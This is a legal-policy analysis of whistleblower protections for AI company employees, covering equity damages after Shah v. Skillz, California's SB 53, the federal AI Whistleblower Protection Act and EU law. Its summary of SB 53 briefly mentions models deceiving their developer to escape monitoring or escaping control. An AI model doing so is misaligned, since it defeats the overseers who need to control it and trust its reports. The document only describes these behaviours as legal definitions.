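
| Who proposed it | Date of the price | Damages |
|---|---|---|
| Skillz's expert | January 2018, when Skillz dismissed him | $41,032 |
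| Shah's expert | March and late June 2021, when staff could first sell | About $11.5 million |
| Skillz's expert, as an alternative | Average from mid-June to early September 2021 | About $6.7 million |

The lowest figure used a price of $1.12 a share, from a valuation prepared for tax purposes. Such valuations tend to be low because a low value reduces tax. The two higher figures come to more than $100 per option, although the shares sold for about $20. Share splits had presumably turned each option into several.

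The jury awarded Shah $11.5 million. The trial judge cut this to $4.4 million, using the alternative figure but leaving out the options he had accepted in place of cash. In April 2024 the California Court of Appeal included those options and set the damages at $6,694,000.

Courts normally value lost shares on the day the company broke the contract, because the owner could have bought replacements that day. Shah couldn't have, because Skillz shares weren't sold on an open market in 2018. The court therefore used prices from after the lock-up ended, when he could first have sold all his shares freely. It reasoned that otherwise a private company could take a dismissed employee's options "with relative impunity" before it listed. It thought Delaware law would also allow a later date. Delaware courts sometimes use the highest price within a reasonable period rather than the average, which can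 give the claimant even more.

Skillz also argued that Shah could have sold privately before the listing, when some shares sold for 96 cents. Skillz had not raised this argument properly at trial, and the court thought the evidence showed that Shah would not have sold then. The company's founders and most of its staff had kept their shares, and Shah had accepted options in place of cash.

This argument would be stronger coming from an AI company, because OpenAI and Anthropic have held large tender offers. An engineer who sold as much as she could in every past offer will struggle to persuade a court that she would have kept the rest until the listing.

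Shah also claimed that Skillz dismissed him in retaliation for demanding his vested benefits. Winning this claim could have brought him punitive damages and legal fees, but he accepted that it would fail unless options were "wages" under California's Labor Code. The court held that they are not, because wages must be fixed or ascertainable "amounts" and an option is only a right to buy shares whose future price nobody knows. It distinguished restricted stock, which has an ascertainable value when the employee receives it. RSUs fall between the two, since the employee pays nothing for the shares but receives them only later.

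After the ruling, someone who reports a crime can still bring a retaliation claim under section 1102.5, whether or not her options count as wages, because that claim depends on her report.

### Does unvested equity count as pay?

A company that retaliates against an employee before her shares vest can stop her from meeting the condition for receiving them. She can point this out if the company argues that the shares were never her pay because they had not vested. The Labor Department's review board accepted similar reasoning about a cash salary in *Barrett v. e-Smart Technologies* (2013). Barrett, the chief operating officer, had cut his salary from $377,000 to $245,000, but he could earn the difference back by meeting performance goals. The board based his back pay on the full $377,000 because the company's retaliation had taken away his chance to earn it.

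Some whistleblowers have recovered equity. Shawn Van Asdale received $955,597, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Amended Judgment in a Civil Case*. The award seems to have been mostly or entirely for lost stock options, which the jury instructions included in the definition of back pay. In Wadler's case, the trial court doubled his stock compensation along with his salary, and the Ninth Circuit reversed the doubling for a reason unrelated to stock.

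Neither case settles the question. IGT asked for a new trial, arguing that Van Asdale had not done enough to limit his losses. The Van Asdales replied that IGT had waived any objection to the definition of back pay, and the judge denied IGT a new trial. No appeals court has ruled on whether Wadler's stock belonged in the doubled amount.

Official definitions of back pay can also help claimants recover lost equity. The Iowa Division of Labor (2022) defines gross back pay as the total taxable earnings the worker would have received. RSUs are taxable when the employee receives the shares, so this definition should include them, but it applies only to retaliation complaints under Iowa's job-safety law.

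Gitau and colleagues call the case law on unvested equity "thin and contested", which seems fair. They cite *Shah* as the latest setback, but the case is weak evidence about unvested shares or federal back pay, because Shah's options had vested and the court was interpreting a California statute.

An engineer should ask for her equity early in the case and bring evidence of its value. In *Jayaraj v. Pro-Pharmaceuticals* (2005), a whistleblower asked for stock options only after a four-day hearing. The judge refused to consider the request, according to *Damages; Damages for Loss to Reputation May Be Awarded*, a digest of Sarbanes-Oxley rulings.

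### Would she have stayed until it vested?

The judge in Perez's case followed a rule from an age discrimination case that courts should assume a dismissed employee would have stayed until retirement unless there is evidence to the contrary. Labor Department rulings also resolve uncertainty about back pay in the employee's favor, because the employer's retaliation created that uncertainty.

Even under these rules, a judge may find a loss too uncertain to compensate. In *Platone v. Atlantic Coast Airlines* (2004), a Labor Department judge denied an employee compensation for missing out on the company's 401(k) because nobody could know whether she would have joined it or how much she would have paid in. An engineer with RSUs has a better claim because her grant states how many shares she would receive and when, and she only had to keep working to get them.

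If a claimant wrote to a colleague that she could not work at the company much longer in good conscience, the company can use that message, which may be its best evidence, to argue that she would have resigned before her next vesting date.

Copying documents can also limit a claimant's award. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), a newspaper dismissed a secretary and learned during her age discrimination case that she had copied confidential papers. The Supreme Court held that back pay should generally stop on the date an employer discovers misconduct for which it would have dismissed the person anyway. If an AI company learns in March that a dismissed engineer had taken files, and it would have dismissed her for that alone, she may lose the shares due to vest in June. A court might make an exception if she took only what she needed for her report.

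### Which day's price?

Suppose Anthropic had dismissed a whistleblower who was due to receive 10,000 shares in April 2026. The shares were worth about $259,000 at that month's tender offer price of $25.91, $830,000 at the listing price in November, and $1,115,000 at the first day's opening price of $111.50. Following the reasoning in *Shah*, a court might instead use an average price from the end of the lock-up in 2027, which could give a higher or lower value than any of these.

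A later valuation date can reduce the employee's award. Skillz's shares fell during the summer of 2021, so using an average price that ran until September gave Shah about $4.9 million less than the jury had awarded him.

### One engineer's loss

A reasonable estimate of what a dismissed engineer lost is:

*lost cash pay + (units that would have vested × price per unit × chance of still being employed) − replacement earnings*

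If she holds options, the price per unit is the share price minus what she would have paid to buy the share.

In this example, the engineer earns $557,000 a year, half in salary and half in equity. The company dismisses her two years into her four-year grant, and she is out of work for the two years until she wins her case. We assume for now that she would certainly have stayed otherwise. The table shows her loss and three possible awards, before interest and legal fees.

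| | Shares still at their grant price | Shares at three times their grant price |
|---|---|---|
| Lost salary | $557,000 | $557,000 |
| Lost equity | $557,000 | $1.67 million |
| **Total loss** | **$1.11 million** | **$2.23 million** |
| Award of salary only | $557,000 (50% of her loss) | $557,000 (25%) |
| Award of double salary | $1.11 million (100%) | $1.11 million (50%) |
| Award of double salary and equity | $2.23 million (200%) | $4.46 million (200%) |

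If the shares have not risen, doubling her salary happens to cover her whole loss. If they have tripled, doubling it covers only half the loss, and including equity would give her another $3.3 million.

Suppose there was only an 80% chance that she would have stayed long enough to receive the shares. With the shares at triple their grant price, her estimated loss falls from $2.23 million to about $1.89 million. A court may not make this calculation, and may award her all the shares if it thinks she would probably have stayed. The percentage is therefore most useful for deciding whether to accept a settlement.

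A new job also reduces the award. If she earned $300,000 elsewhere, her back pay falls by that amount. Under Dodd-Frank it probably falls by $600,000, because the court subtracts her earnings before doubling the back pay. She would then have less money overall than if she had stayed unemployed, although a court can reduce her award if she did not look for work.

An engineer deciding whether to report does not know whether she would win, so the prospect of double pay is less generous than it may look. If she expects an even chance of winning, a doubled award that includes equity equals, on average, what she stands to lose. If the court doubles only her salary and the shares have tripled, the average award is a quarter of her loss.

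### Do current remedies cover only 20 to 30% of the harm?

Gitau and colleagues argue that "a remedy covering 20–30% of the actual economic harm is not adequate". They do not explain how they calculated the range, but readers can check it against the engineer's figures.

If half of a claimant's pay is in equity, an award of salary alone covers 30% of her loss when the shares have risen to about 2.3 times their grant price, and 20% when they have risen to four times. If equity is 57% of her pay, the top of the range given for Anthropic, the award covers 30% at about 1.8 times the grant price and 20% at about 3 times. Recent AI staff have seen gains this large. Anthropic's listing price was 3.2 times the price in its tender offer seven months earlier.

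Gitau and colleagues' range of 20 to 30% is realistic if a court reads the law narrowly, awards salary once and ignores equity. It is too low under Dodd-Frank or the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, both of which double back pay. For the same rises in the share price, doubling the engineer's salary would cover 40 to 60% of her loss. Gitau and colleagues think the AI bill, as written, would probably also let courts include unvested equity. The range is also too low under Sarbanes-Oxley if the court takes seriously the duty to make her whole.

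### Writing equity into the AI bill

They propose removing the doubt by amending the bill to define back pay as "including benefits such as, but not limited to, equity or equity-like compensation". This wording would cover OpenAI's profit participation units as well as ordinary shares. A senior employee could then decide whether to report without guessing how a judge would classify most of her pay.

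The amendment would leave open two of the hardest questions, namely which date sets the share price and whether courts should assume that a dismissed employee would have stayed. It also keeps the bill's phrase "otherwise owed", so a company could still argue that it did not owe unvested shares to someone who no longer worked there. Congress could answer that argument by adding that back pay includes any equity that would have vested if the company had not retaliated.

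Including equity in awards would help the whistleblower much more than it would deter the company. Gitau and colleagues also argue that larger awards would deter companies, because a $600,000 payout means little to one that spends $6 billion a year on stock pay, but even $4.46 million, the largest award in the table, is less than 0.1% of that spending. Their separate proposal for fines based on revenue is a better deterrent.

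The main objection is that damages for lost equity are speculative, as Gitau and colleagues acknowledge some courts have said. This objection is strongest for a small start-up whose shares nobody trades. It is much weaker for Anthropic, whose shares now have a daily market price, and weaker for OpenAI, whose tender offers provide at least an occasional price. By the time a court awards back pay, it can look up what happened to the shares, so it has to guess only what the employee would have done. For shares due to vest after the judgment, it would also have to guess their price.

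Accelerated vesting, which they suggest as a form of front pay, could avoid that second guess. A company that lost a retaliation case would have to give the whistleblower her remaining unvested shares at once. If the engineer had been dismissed after one year and won two years later, a quarter of her grant would still be unvested. Those shares would be worth about $280,000 at the grant price, or $840,000 if they had tripled, and nobody would have to forecast their value a year ahead.

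Accelerated vesting would overcompensate someone who was about to leave anyway, or who already had a generous grant from a new employer. Gitau and colleagues compare it to the SEC's whistleblower awards and expect it to encourage reports. The comparison is loose, because a whistleblower can receive an SEC award without having suffered retaliation. Accelerated vesting would make reporting less frightening, but it would pay only people who had suffered retaliation and proved it. An engineer whose company listened to her warning would get nothing extra.

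## United States laws for AI staff, enacted and proposed

An engineer can receive doubled back pay only if a law protects the engineer's report. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help the people who signed the Right to Warn letter, because the risks they feared "weren't illegal yet", as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch put it in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026).

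Lawmakers can close the gap by protecting reports of danger directly, or by requiring companies to follow published safety plans, so that ignoring a plan becomes a violation that staff can report. California's SB 53 partly does both, but gives its strongest protection to a small group of employees.

### Who can use SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

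The act's employment rules protect only a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this makes a catastrophe more likely.

A researcher who tests whether models help people make weapons almost certainly qualifies, but an engineer who builds training software and reads the same test results in a shared document probably does not. The company can influence who qualifies because it writes the job descriptions. The definition doesn't mention contractors or former employees.

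A covered employee can report that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. She needs reasonable cause to believe this, but the company need not have broken any law. The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight or escaping its developer's control. A model that gave thousands of patients bad medical advice would probably not count.

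She can also report violations of SB 53's transparency rules, which require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The rules also forbid false or misleading statements about those risks. Other staff can report these violations too, because section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach of the law, and SB 53 expressly preserves that right.

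Suppose a company's plan promises to test whether every model could help with biological weapons. If the training engineer tells her manager that the company skipped the test, section 1102.5 protects her. If the company ran the test, followed its plan and decided to release a dangerous model anyway, only her colleague on the safety team is protected if they object.

### Contracts, the anonymous channel and remedies

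Under SB 53, a covered employee can report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, her manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. She can use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The act does not protect a report to a journalist or an outside researcher.

A developer also must not make, adopt or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. Entering into such a contract breaks the law even if nobody tries to report anything. OpenAI's old exit agreement, which banned all criticism for life, would be hard to defend under this rule if a company gave it to a departing safety researcher today, though the company might argue that she was no longer an "employee" once she left.

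The word "prevents" in SB 53 is narrower than "impede" in the SEC's Rule 21F-17. A vague clause may discourage a cautious employee from reporting without preventing her from doing so. SB 53 also sets no specific fine for an unlawful clause. Its penalties of up to $1 million apply to the transparency rules, so a company risks less by using an unlawful contract than by failing to publish its safety plan.

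Developers above the $500 million threshold must give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response, and share reports with its directors and officers every quarter. It doesn't have to share a report with a director or officer accused in it. This is more than many corporate hotlines offer, but the company still runs the channel, so staff don't get the independent recipient that the Right to Warn signatories wanted.

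An employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the standard for protection against retaliation is higher. If the company identifies her and punishes her, she must show that she had reasonable cause for that belief.

SB 53 uses the same two-step burden of proof as section 1102.5. A successful claimant can recover her legal fees. SB 53 doesn't list damages or mention equity, so a court would have to decide how to compensate her for lost shares.

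A whistleblower can also ask a judge for a temporary order as soon as there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and an appeal does not suspend the order. This could be especially useful to someone with equity, because an order issued before the company cancels her shares can spare her years of argument about their value.

### New York and Illinois rely on older laws

New York's RAISE Act, which covers the most capable AI models and takes effect on 1 January 2027, contains no whistleblower protections. But section 740 of the state's Labor Law already protects staff in every industry who report what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The danger need not be illegal or catastrophic. The section also covers former employees and most independent contractors.

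The training engineer would therefore have much better protection in a New York office than in San Francisco. She would have two years to sue and could recover lost wages, benefits and "other remuneration", which gives her a good argument for including equity. She must usually make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body, with exceptions including imminent and serious dangers. New York's Attorney General called for AI whistleblowers to come forward in 2026, but staff who respond may need to raise the problem at work first.

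Since January 2025, Illinois's general Whistleblower Act has protected good-faith reports, made to a supervisor or a public body, of a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Employees in Illinois therefore do not have to depend on SB 315, the state's law on frontier models.

These general laws also become more useful as states regulate AI. For example, once a state requires a company to report safety incidents, hiding one is illegal, and an employee who reveals it to a regulator is reporting an ordinary violation of law.

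### What the federal bill would protect

The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would give staff in every state some protection for reporting dangers. It lets them report an "AI violation", which can be either of two things:

- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI
- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

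They could also report an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI. An engineer who warned that a foreign government could copy her company's best model would not have to show that anyone had tried.

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond" from the bill. No other federal whistleblower law contains them, and the bill does not define an appropriate response. The company could point to almost any response, such as setting up a committee, and argue that the employee had no protection. They also object that the employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. This slightly overstates the problem, because the bill protects an employee who reasonably believes both.

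The phrase causes more trouble when an employee reports a danger for the first time. Suppose she finds on Monday that a model helps people make weapons, tells her manager that afternoon and loses her job on Tuesday. The company could argue that she had no failure to report, because it had not yet had a chance to respond to the danger. A law meant to encourage early warnings should not allow that argument.

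The bill defines an employer as anyone in commerce who pays a person for work, with no minimum size. It would therefore cover staff at AI companies and also, for example, a nurse who reports that her hospital's diagnostic software is missing strokes. It would also cover contractors and former staff. The table compares who could bring a claim against an AI company after reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, such as help with biological weapons.

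| Person who reports the danger | California | New York | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who tests models for weapons risks | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Engineer with no safety duties | Probably not | Yes | Probably |
| Independent contractor | Probably not | Usually | Probably |
| Former employee | Unclear | Yes | Probably |
| Outside evaluator whom the company does not pay | No | Probably not | Probably not |

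The bill would protect an employee who reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, her supervisor, or a colleague she reasonably believes can investigate or fix the problem. It would also protect testimony and other help with an official investigation.

Her report must be a "lawful act", which could be a problem if she hands over confidential documents. A 2016 federal law protects people from trade-secret claims when they give secrets to the government in confidence to report a suspected legal violation. It does not clearly protect someone reporting a danger that breaks no law. A company could therefore argue that she had no right to hand over the test results, even though the bill protected the warning itself.

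### Money, arbitration and the burden of proof

A successful claimant would get her job back, double back pay with interest, compensation including legal costs, and "any other appropriate remedy". That last phrase could let a court restore cancelled shares.

No contract could waive the rights in the bill or force a whistleblower into arbitration before she sought relief. This would greatly help staff at private companies, whose employers can usually send Dodd-Frank and California claims to arbitration. Read literally, the ban on waivers could also make disputes hard to settle, since a settlement normally includes a release of claims. Courts might avoid this by applying the ban only to claims that have not yet arisen.

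The bill's Labor Department procedure, including the contributing-factor standard, comes from section 42121(b) of title 49, a law protecting airline whistleblowers. Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same procedure and also expressly applies its burdens of proof to lawsuits in federal court, while the AI bill applies them only to complaints at the Labor Department. If a case moved to court, the company could argue, as employers can under Dodd-Frank, that the words "because of" set a stricter standard. The whistleblower could answer that the lawsuit continues the same complaint, but Congress could prevent the dispute by adding a sentence that applies the same burdens of proof in court.

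The contributing-factor standard matters most when the two sides give different reasons for a dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denied, and said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns. Under this standard, someone in her position could win even if the employer had more than one motive.

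### A six-year deadline that could end after 90 days

The bill appears to give whistleblowers a long time to sue. A lawsuit can't begin more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after the employee knew or should have known the important facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. Gitau and colleagues read this as allowing a lawsuit until the later of the first two deadlines. The ten-year limit makes little sense otherwise, but the safer assumption for an employee is that she has only three years from learning the facts.

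She can go to court only after complaining to the Labor Department and waiting 180 days without a final decision. The bill sets no deadline of its own for that complaint, but the airline law gives her 90 days. If she misses that deadline, the six years may be useless to her.

An engineer who learned on 5 January that her job would end on 1 October would probably have until 5 April to complain under the AI bill and until 4 July under Sarbanes-Oxley.

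A whistleblower could argue that Congress would not have written a six-year limit if it wanted most claims to expire after three months. To accept this, a court would have to explain why the bill borrowed the procedure without its deadline. Gitau and colleagues treat the six-year period as meeting best practice and do not propose changing it. Sarbanes-Oxley also had a 90-day deadline originally, and Congress doubled it in 2010. The AI bill should state its own deadline, preferably longer than 90 days.

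### Three tests of the bill

The bill covers former employees and forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment". This settles whether former employees are protected from retaliation after they leave, a question on which courts have disagreed under the False Claims Act. The bill would apply, for example, if an engineer told her manager about a dangerous model, resigned, and found three months later that the company had cancelled her vested equity because of her report. It would probably also apply if the company excluded her from a tender offer for that reason.

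The bill would probably not have protected Daniel Kokotajlo, whose case Sayidali and colleagues use to show why AI staff need a law. OpenAI threatened to cancel his equity because he had not signed an exit agreement, rather than because he had reported something. The bill would have stopped OpenAI from enforcing the agreement against him for a later report to a regulator, but it does not forbid a company to cancel someone's equity for refusing to sign.

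The bill gives no claim to an engineer who stays silent because she assumes a non-disparagement clause bars her from speaking to regulators. No agency could penalise the company merely for writing the clause. SB 53 already gives safety staff in California better protection in this situation.

The bill does not protect an engineer's report to the press, even if she has already told her manager and a regulator and both have ignored her.

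### Amendments to close the gaps

Gitau and colleagues propose making it unlawful to "impede, interfere with, restrict, or discourage" a protected report. The ban would cover any agreement that a person could reasonably understand to restrict reporting, so a company could not defend a vague clause by saying it never meant to enforce it.

They also want the Labor Department to be able to fine an organisation up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, and an individual up to $10,000. A company with $5 billion in revenue could be fined up to $50 million per violation, about eleven times the largest award calculated for the engineer who lost salary and equity. As drafted, the fines apply only to violations of subsection (a), which bans retaliation. Unless Congress puts the ban on impeding reports in the same subsection, a company could use a silencing clause without risking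 a fine.

A company might also challenge the way the department imposed the fine. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people have a right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks to fine them for securities fraud. But the Court has allowed agencies to impose some workplace safety fines without a jury, so the result of such a challenge is hard to predict.

Gitau and colleagues would also make deliberate retaliation a crime, with up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the victim had reported a substantial and specific danger. They expect few prosecutions but think personal liability would make managers more careful. A federal law already allows up to ten years in prison for retaliating against someone who gives law enforcement truthful information about a federal crime, but it does not help someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

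The amendment would also protect **outside evaluators**. AI companies increasingly let independent organisations test their models before release, sometimes through an unpaid partnership. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised that month to give outside evaluators access inside the company, and that OpenAI said it would match this. An evaluator might discover that a company had published only the favourable results. Without the amendment, she would have no claim if the company ended her access or pressed her employer to remove her from the project, because the company neither employs nor pays her. The amendment would protect anyone to whom a company had given access to a non-public system under a written agreement, and would let her sue directly if a complaint to the Labor Department was not appropriate.

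Many AI researchers depend on their employer for a visa. A dismissed worker on an H-1B, a common visa for skilled staff, generally has at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. She may have to sell her home and move her family just as she loses her unvested shares. Under the amendment, withdrawing her visa petition because of a report would count as retaliation. If she made a credible case, the government would let her stay and work for up to two years, with renewals while her complaint was pending. Some people might file weak complaints to gain time, but protection that came only after a final ruling would be too late for nearly everyone.

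The proposal on **public disclosure** would protect an employee who went to the press if any of these were true:

- She had already reported the problem and nobody had taken adequate action within a reasonable time.
- She reasonably believed that there was an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety.
- She reasonably believed that reporting through other channels would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

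The protection would not cover classified information. Gitau and colleagues say that protecting employees who go directly to the public is unprecedented in the United States. That is broadly true for employees of private companies, but federal employees already have such a right in some cases. Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that the government planned to remove marshals from certain overnight flights. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Whistleblower Protection Act could cover his disclosure, because no statute had specifically prohibited it.

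The condition about retaliation may be too easy to meet, since most people who consider whistleblowing fear retaliation. Congress could limit that condition to cases where the employee also had good reason to think a regulator would not act.

Some of the smaller proposals would fix obvious omissions in the bill. Gitau and colleagues would extend its protection to employees who report a breach of state AI law, help a colleague make a report or refuse an order to break the law. They also want courts to be able to issue temporary orders during a case. The airline procedure already allows the Labor Department to order reinstatement before a full hearing, so this change would mainly help people who had lost something other than a job, such as a place in a share sale.

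### The case against the bill

The bill covers far more than the companies that prompted it. A three-person start-up that uses an AI system to screen invoices could face a federal complaint, and defending against one can cost more than a small firm earns. Congress could limit the danger clause to companies that develop advanced models, as SB 53 does, or exempt very small employers. Either change would leave some people unprotected, perhaps including the nurse with the faulty diagnostic software.

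Employers could also object that the bill would make Labor Department investigators and jurors judge questions on which AI experts disagree. If some respected scientists think advanced AI could kill everyone and others think this absurd, an employee could call almost any new model dangerous and claim that her belief was reasonable. The word "specific" limits this considerably, because a general fear of powerful AI would not qualify, though a test result showing that a model helps with a particular weapon could. Investigators would also only have to decide whether her belief was reasonable, as they already do with complaints about aircraft and nuclear plants.

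Leaks are a more serious concern. The bill lets staff report to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, and a careless office could reveal details that helped a competitor or a terrorist. A designated office with secure systems and technical staff would be a safer first recipient. But if it were the only recipient, an employee would have nowhere else to report if it ignored her.

As some managers fear, a weak employee will sometimes report a danger to make herself harder to dismiss, and the clear-and-convincing standard makes such a case expensive to defend. A company that kept honest performance records before the report should still usually win. None of these objections justifies leaving reports of serious danger unprotected, but the first and third are good reasons to draft the bill more carefully.

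### Where the bill stands

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with two other Republican senators and three Democrats. According to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a statement from Grassley's office, 22 organisations wrote in support to the chairman of the Senate's Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee, which has jurisdiction over the bill.

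In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the attempt failed and that the bill was still pending on 5 November, but does not name an objector or give a reason. Lau and colleagues reported that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, and Grassley's may have been one of them. The White House was then promoting voluntary commitments by AI companies over new regulation.

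The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will expire. Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Half the bill's original Senate sponsors are Democrats, so the next Congress may be more receptive, but someone will have to introduce the bill again. Reintroducing it would also be an easy opportunity to correct the 90-day deadline and the burden of proof.

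### Could federal law remove the state protections?

Congress can override state law, and several proposals would do this for some AI rules. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and consider withholding money from states that had them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The order could not cancel SB 53 by itself, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

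Federal pressure can still stop a new state law. A Utah bill would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue and imposed safety and child-protection duties on developers. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The White House objected to the whole bill, so there is little reason to think the whistleblower section caused the opposition.

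In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which included whistleblower protections. It would also have blocked, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while preserving state laws that apply generally, as Hendrix explained in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 cover every industry, so they would probably survive such a law. SB 53's employment rules would be at greater risk because they apply only to AI developers.

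Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills. Trahan's office told Saxena for *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would replace state safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast reported that the act would bar states from requiring risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

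Those words do not obviously cover a ban on retaliation, so SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic danger might remain. But cancelling the transparency duties would remove many of the violations that other staff can report. The training engineer who revealed that her company had skipped a promised weapons test would no longer be reporting a breach of California's AI law and would need to find a breach of the new federal rules instead.

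Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in October 2026. It would have overridden some state AI laws, including SB 53, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). After AI safety groups criticised the draft, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would revise the bill's wording on state law.

Lau and colleagues reported that Trahan has also been rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, though Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. That approach would be safer for whistleblowers. A court might still have to decide which law was weaker if, say, the federal law covered more employees but California's offered faster court orders.

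Grassley's bill has no clause that overrides or preserves state law. Courts would probably let an employee bring claims under both the bill and state law. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), the Supreme Court allowed a laboratory technician who had reported radioactive contamination to bring a state claim even though a federal law protected nuclear whistleblowers. The AI bill could remove any doubt by copying the sentence in Sarbanes-Oxley that preserves everyone's rights under state law.

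## European and British law, and the Google DeepMind contracts

An AI engineer in Dublin or London often holds shares in the same American company as her colleagues in San Francisco, but European or British law protects her if she reports a problem. Both bodies of law can protect a warning she gives to a newspaper, which American law rarely does for private-sector staff. Neither lists lost shares as a form of retaliation, so she would have to rely on their more general wording.

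### Lost pay under the EU Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) required every member state to pass a whistleblower law by December 2021. It sets minimum standards for protecting people who report breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety, financial services, privacy and public health. It covers employees, contractors, job applicants and former workers who have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true.

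The Directive defines retaliation as "any direct or indirect act or omission" that a report prompts and that causes unjustified harm in a work-related context. Its examples include dismissal, lower wages, withheld promotion, financial penalties and "financial loss, including loss of business and loss of income". Threats also count. The list does not mention bonuses or shares, but it is not exhaustive, and cancelled shares are a financial loss. Not inviting someone to a tender offer would be an omission.

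Under the Directive, an engineer who goes to court has to show that she made a report and suffered a loss. The court then presumes that the loss was retaliation, and whoever caused it must prove "duly justified grounds". Sarbanes-Oxley has no such presumption, and California's lasts only 90 days. The Directive's has no time limit, so it also helps someone who misses a share sale many months after her report. However, American law often requires the employer's proof to be clear and convincing, and the Directive does not.

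The burden of proof falls on "the person who has taken the detrimental measure", who need not be the employer. This wording could matter a great deal to AI staff in Europe, because their employer's American parent company usually grants the shares and decides who may sell them.

Staff cannot sign away their rights under the Directive in any contract or policy, including an agreement to arbitrate future disputes. Someone who makes a protected report does not breach a confidentiality agreement if she had reasonable grounds to think she needed to disclose the information to reveal the wrongdoing. A clause that cancels shares for revealing secrets should therefore have no effect on such a report. Member states must also penalise anyone who hinders reporting, which could include a company that merely writes a silencing clause.

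### How national laws differ

A directive binds governments, and an employee generally cannot use it directly against a private company, so she has to sue under her own country's law. The Directive calls for "full compensation" but leaves the details to each country.

**France** protects reports of a threat or harm to the general interest, even if nobody has broken a law. An engineer at the French AI developer Mistral could therefore report a dangerous model without finding a legal violation. A judge can also order the employer to advance money for the whistleblower's legal costs, and for her living costs if her finances have seriously worsened.

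**Ireland**, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, protects reports that someone's health or safety is in danger. Its Workplace Relations Commission can award at most five years' pay. For an engineer who earns €280,000 in salary and the same amount in shares, the limit would be €2.8 million if "pay" includes the shares and €1.4 million if it doesn't.

**Germany** adopted its whistleblower law so late that the EU's Court of Justice ordered it to pay €34 million. The law entitles whistleblowers to compensation for financial losses, but parliament dropped a proposed right to compensation for distress. German employment law also gives equity some protection. In March 2025 the Federal Labour Court ruled that a company could not cancel an employee's vested virtual options when he resigned, because he had earned them by working. An engineer whose employer used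 a clause like OpenAI's could cite that ruling whether or not she had reported anything.

### The AI Act's link to the Directive

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the Directive to reports of breaches of the act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* dates the start of this protection to 2 August 2026. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* reported the European Commission's warning that, before that date, the law did not protect staff from retaliation if they broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the act. Some staff could already rely on the Directive's rules on product safety or privacy.

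The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, left Article 87 unchanged but postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Most now start in December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices start in August 2028. Until a duty takes effect, a company that does not meet it generally does not breach the AI Act, so Article 87 may not cover an employee who reports the company.

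The duties of companies that develop general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that developers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

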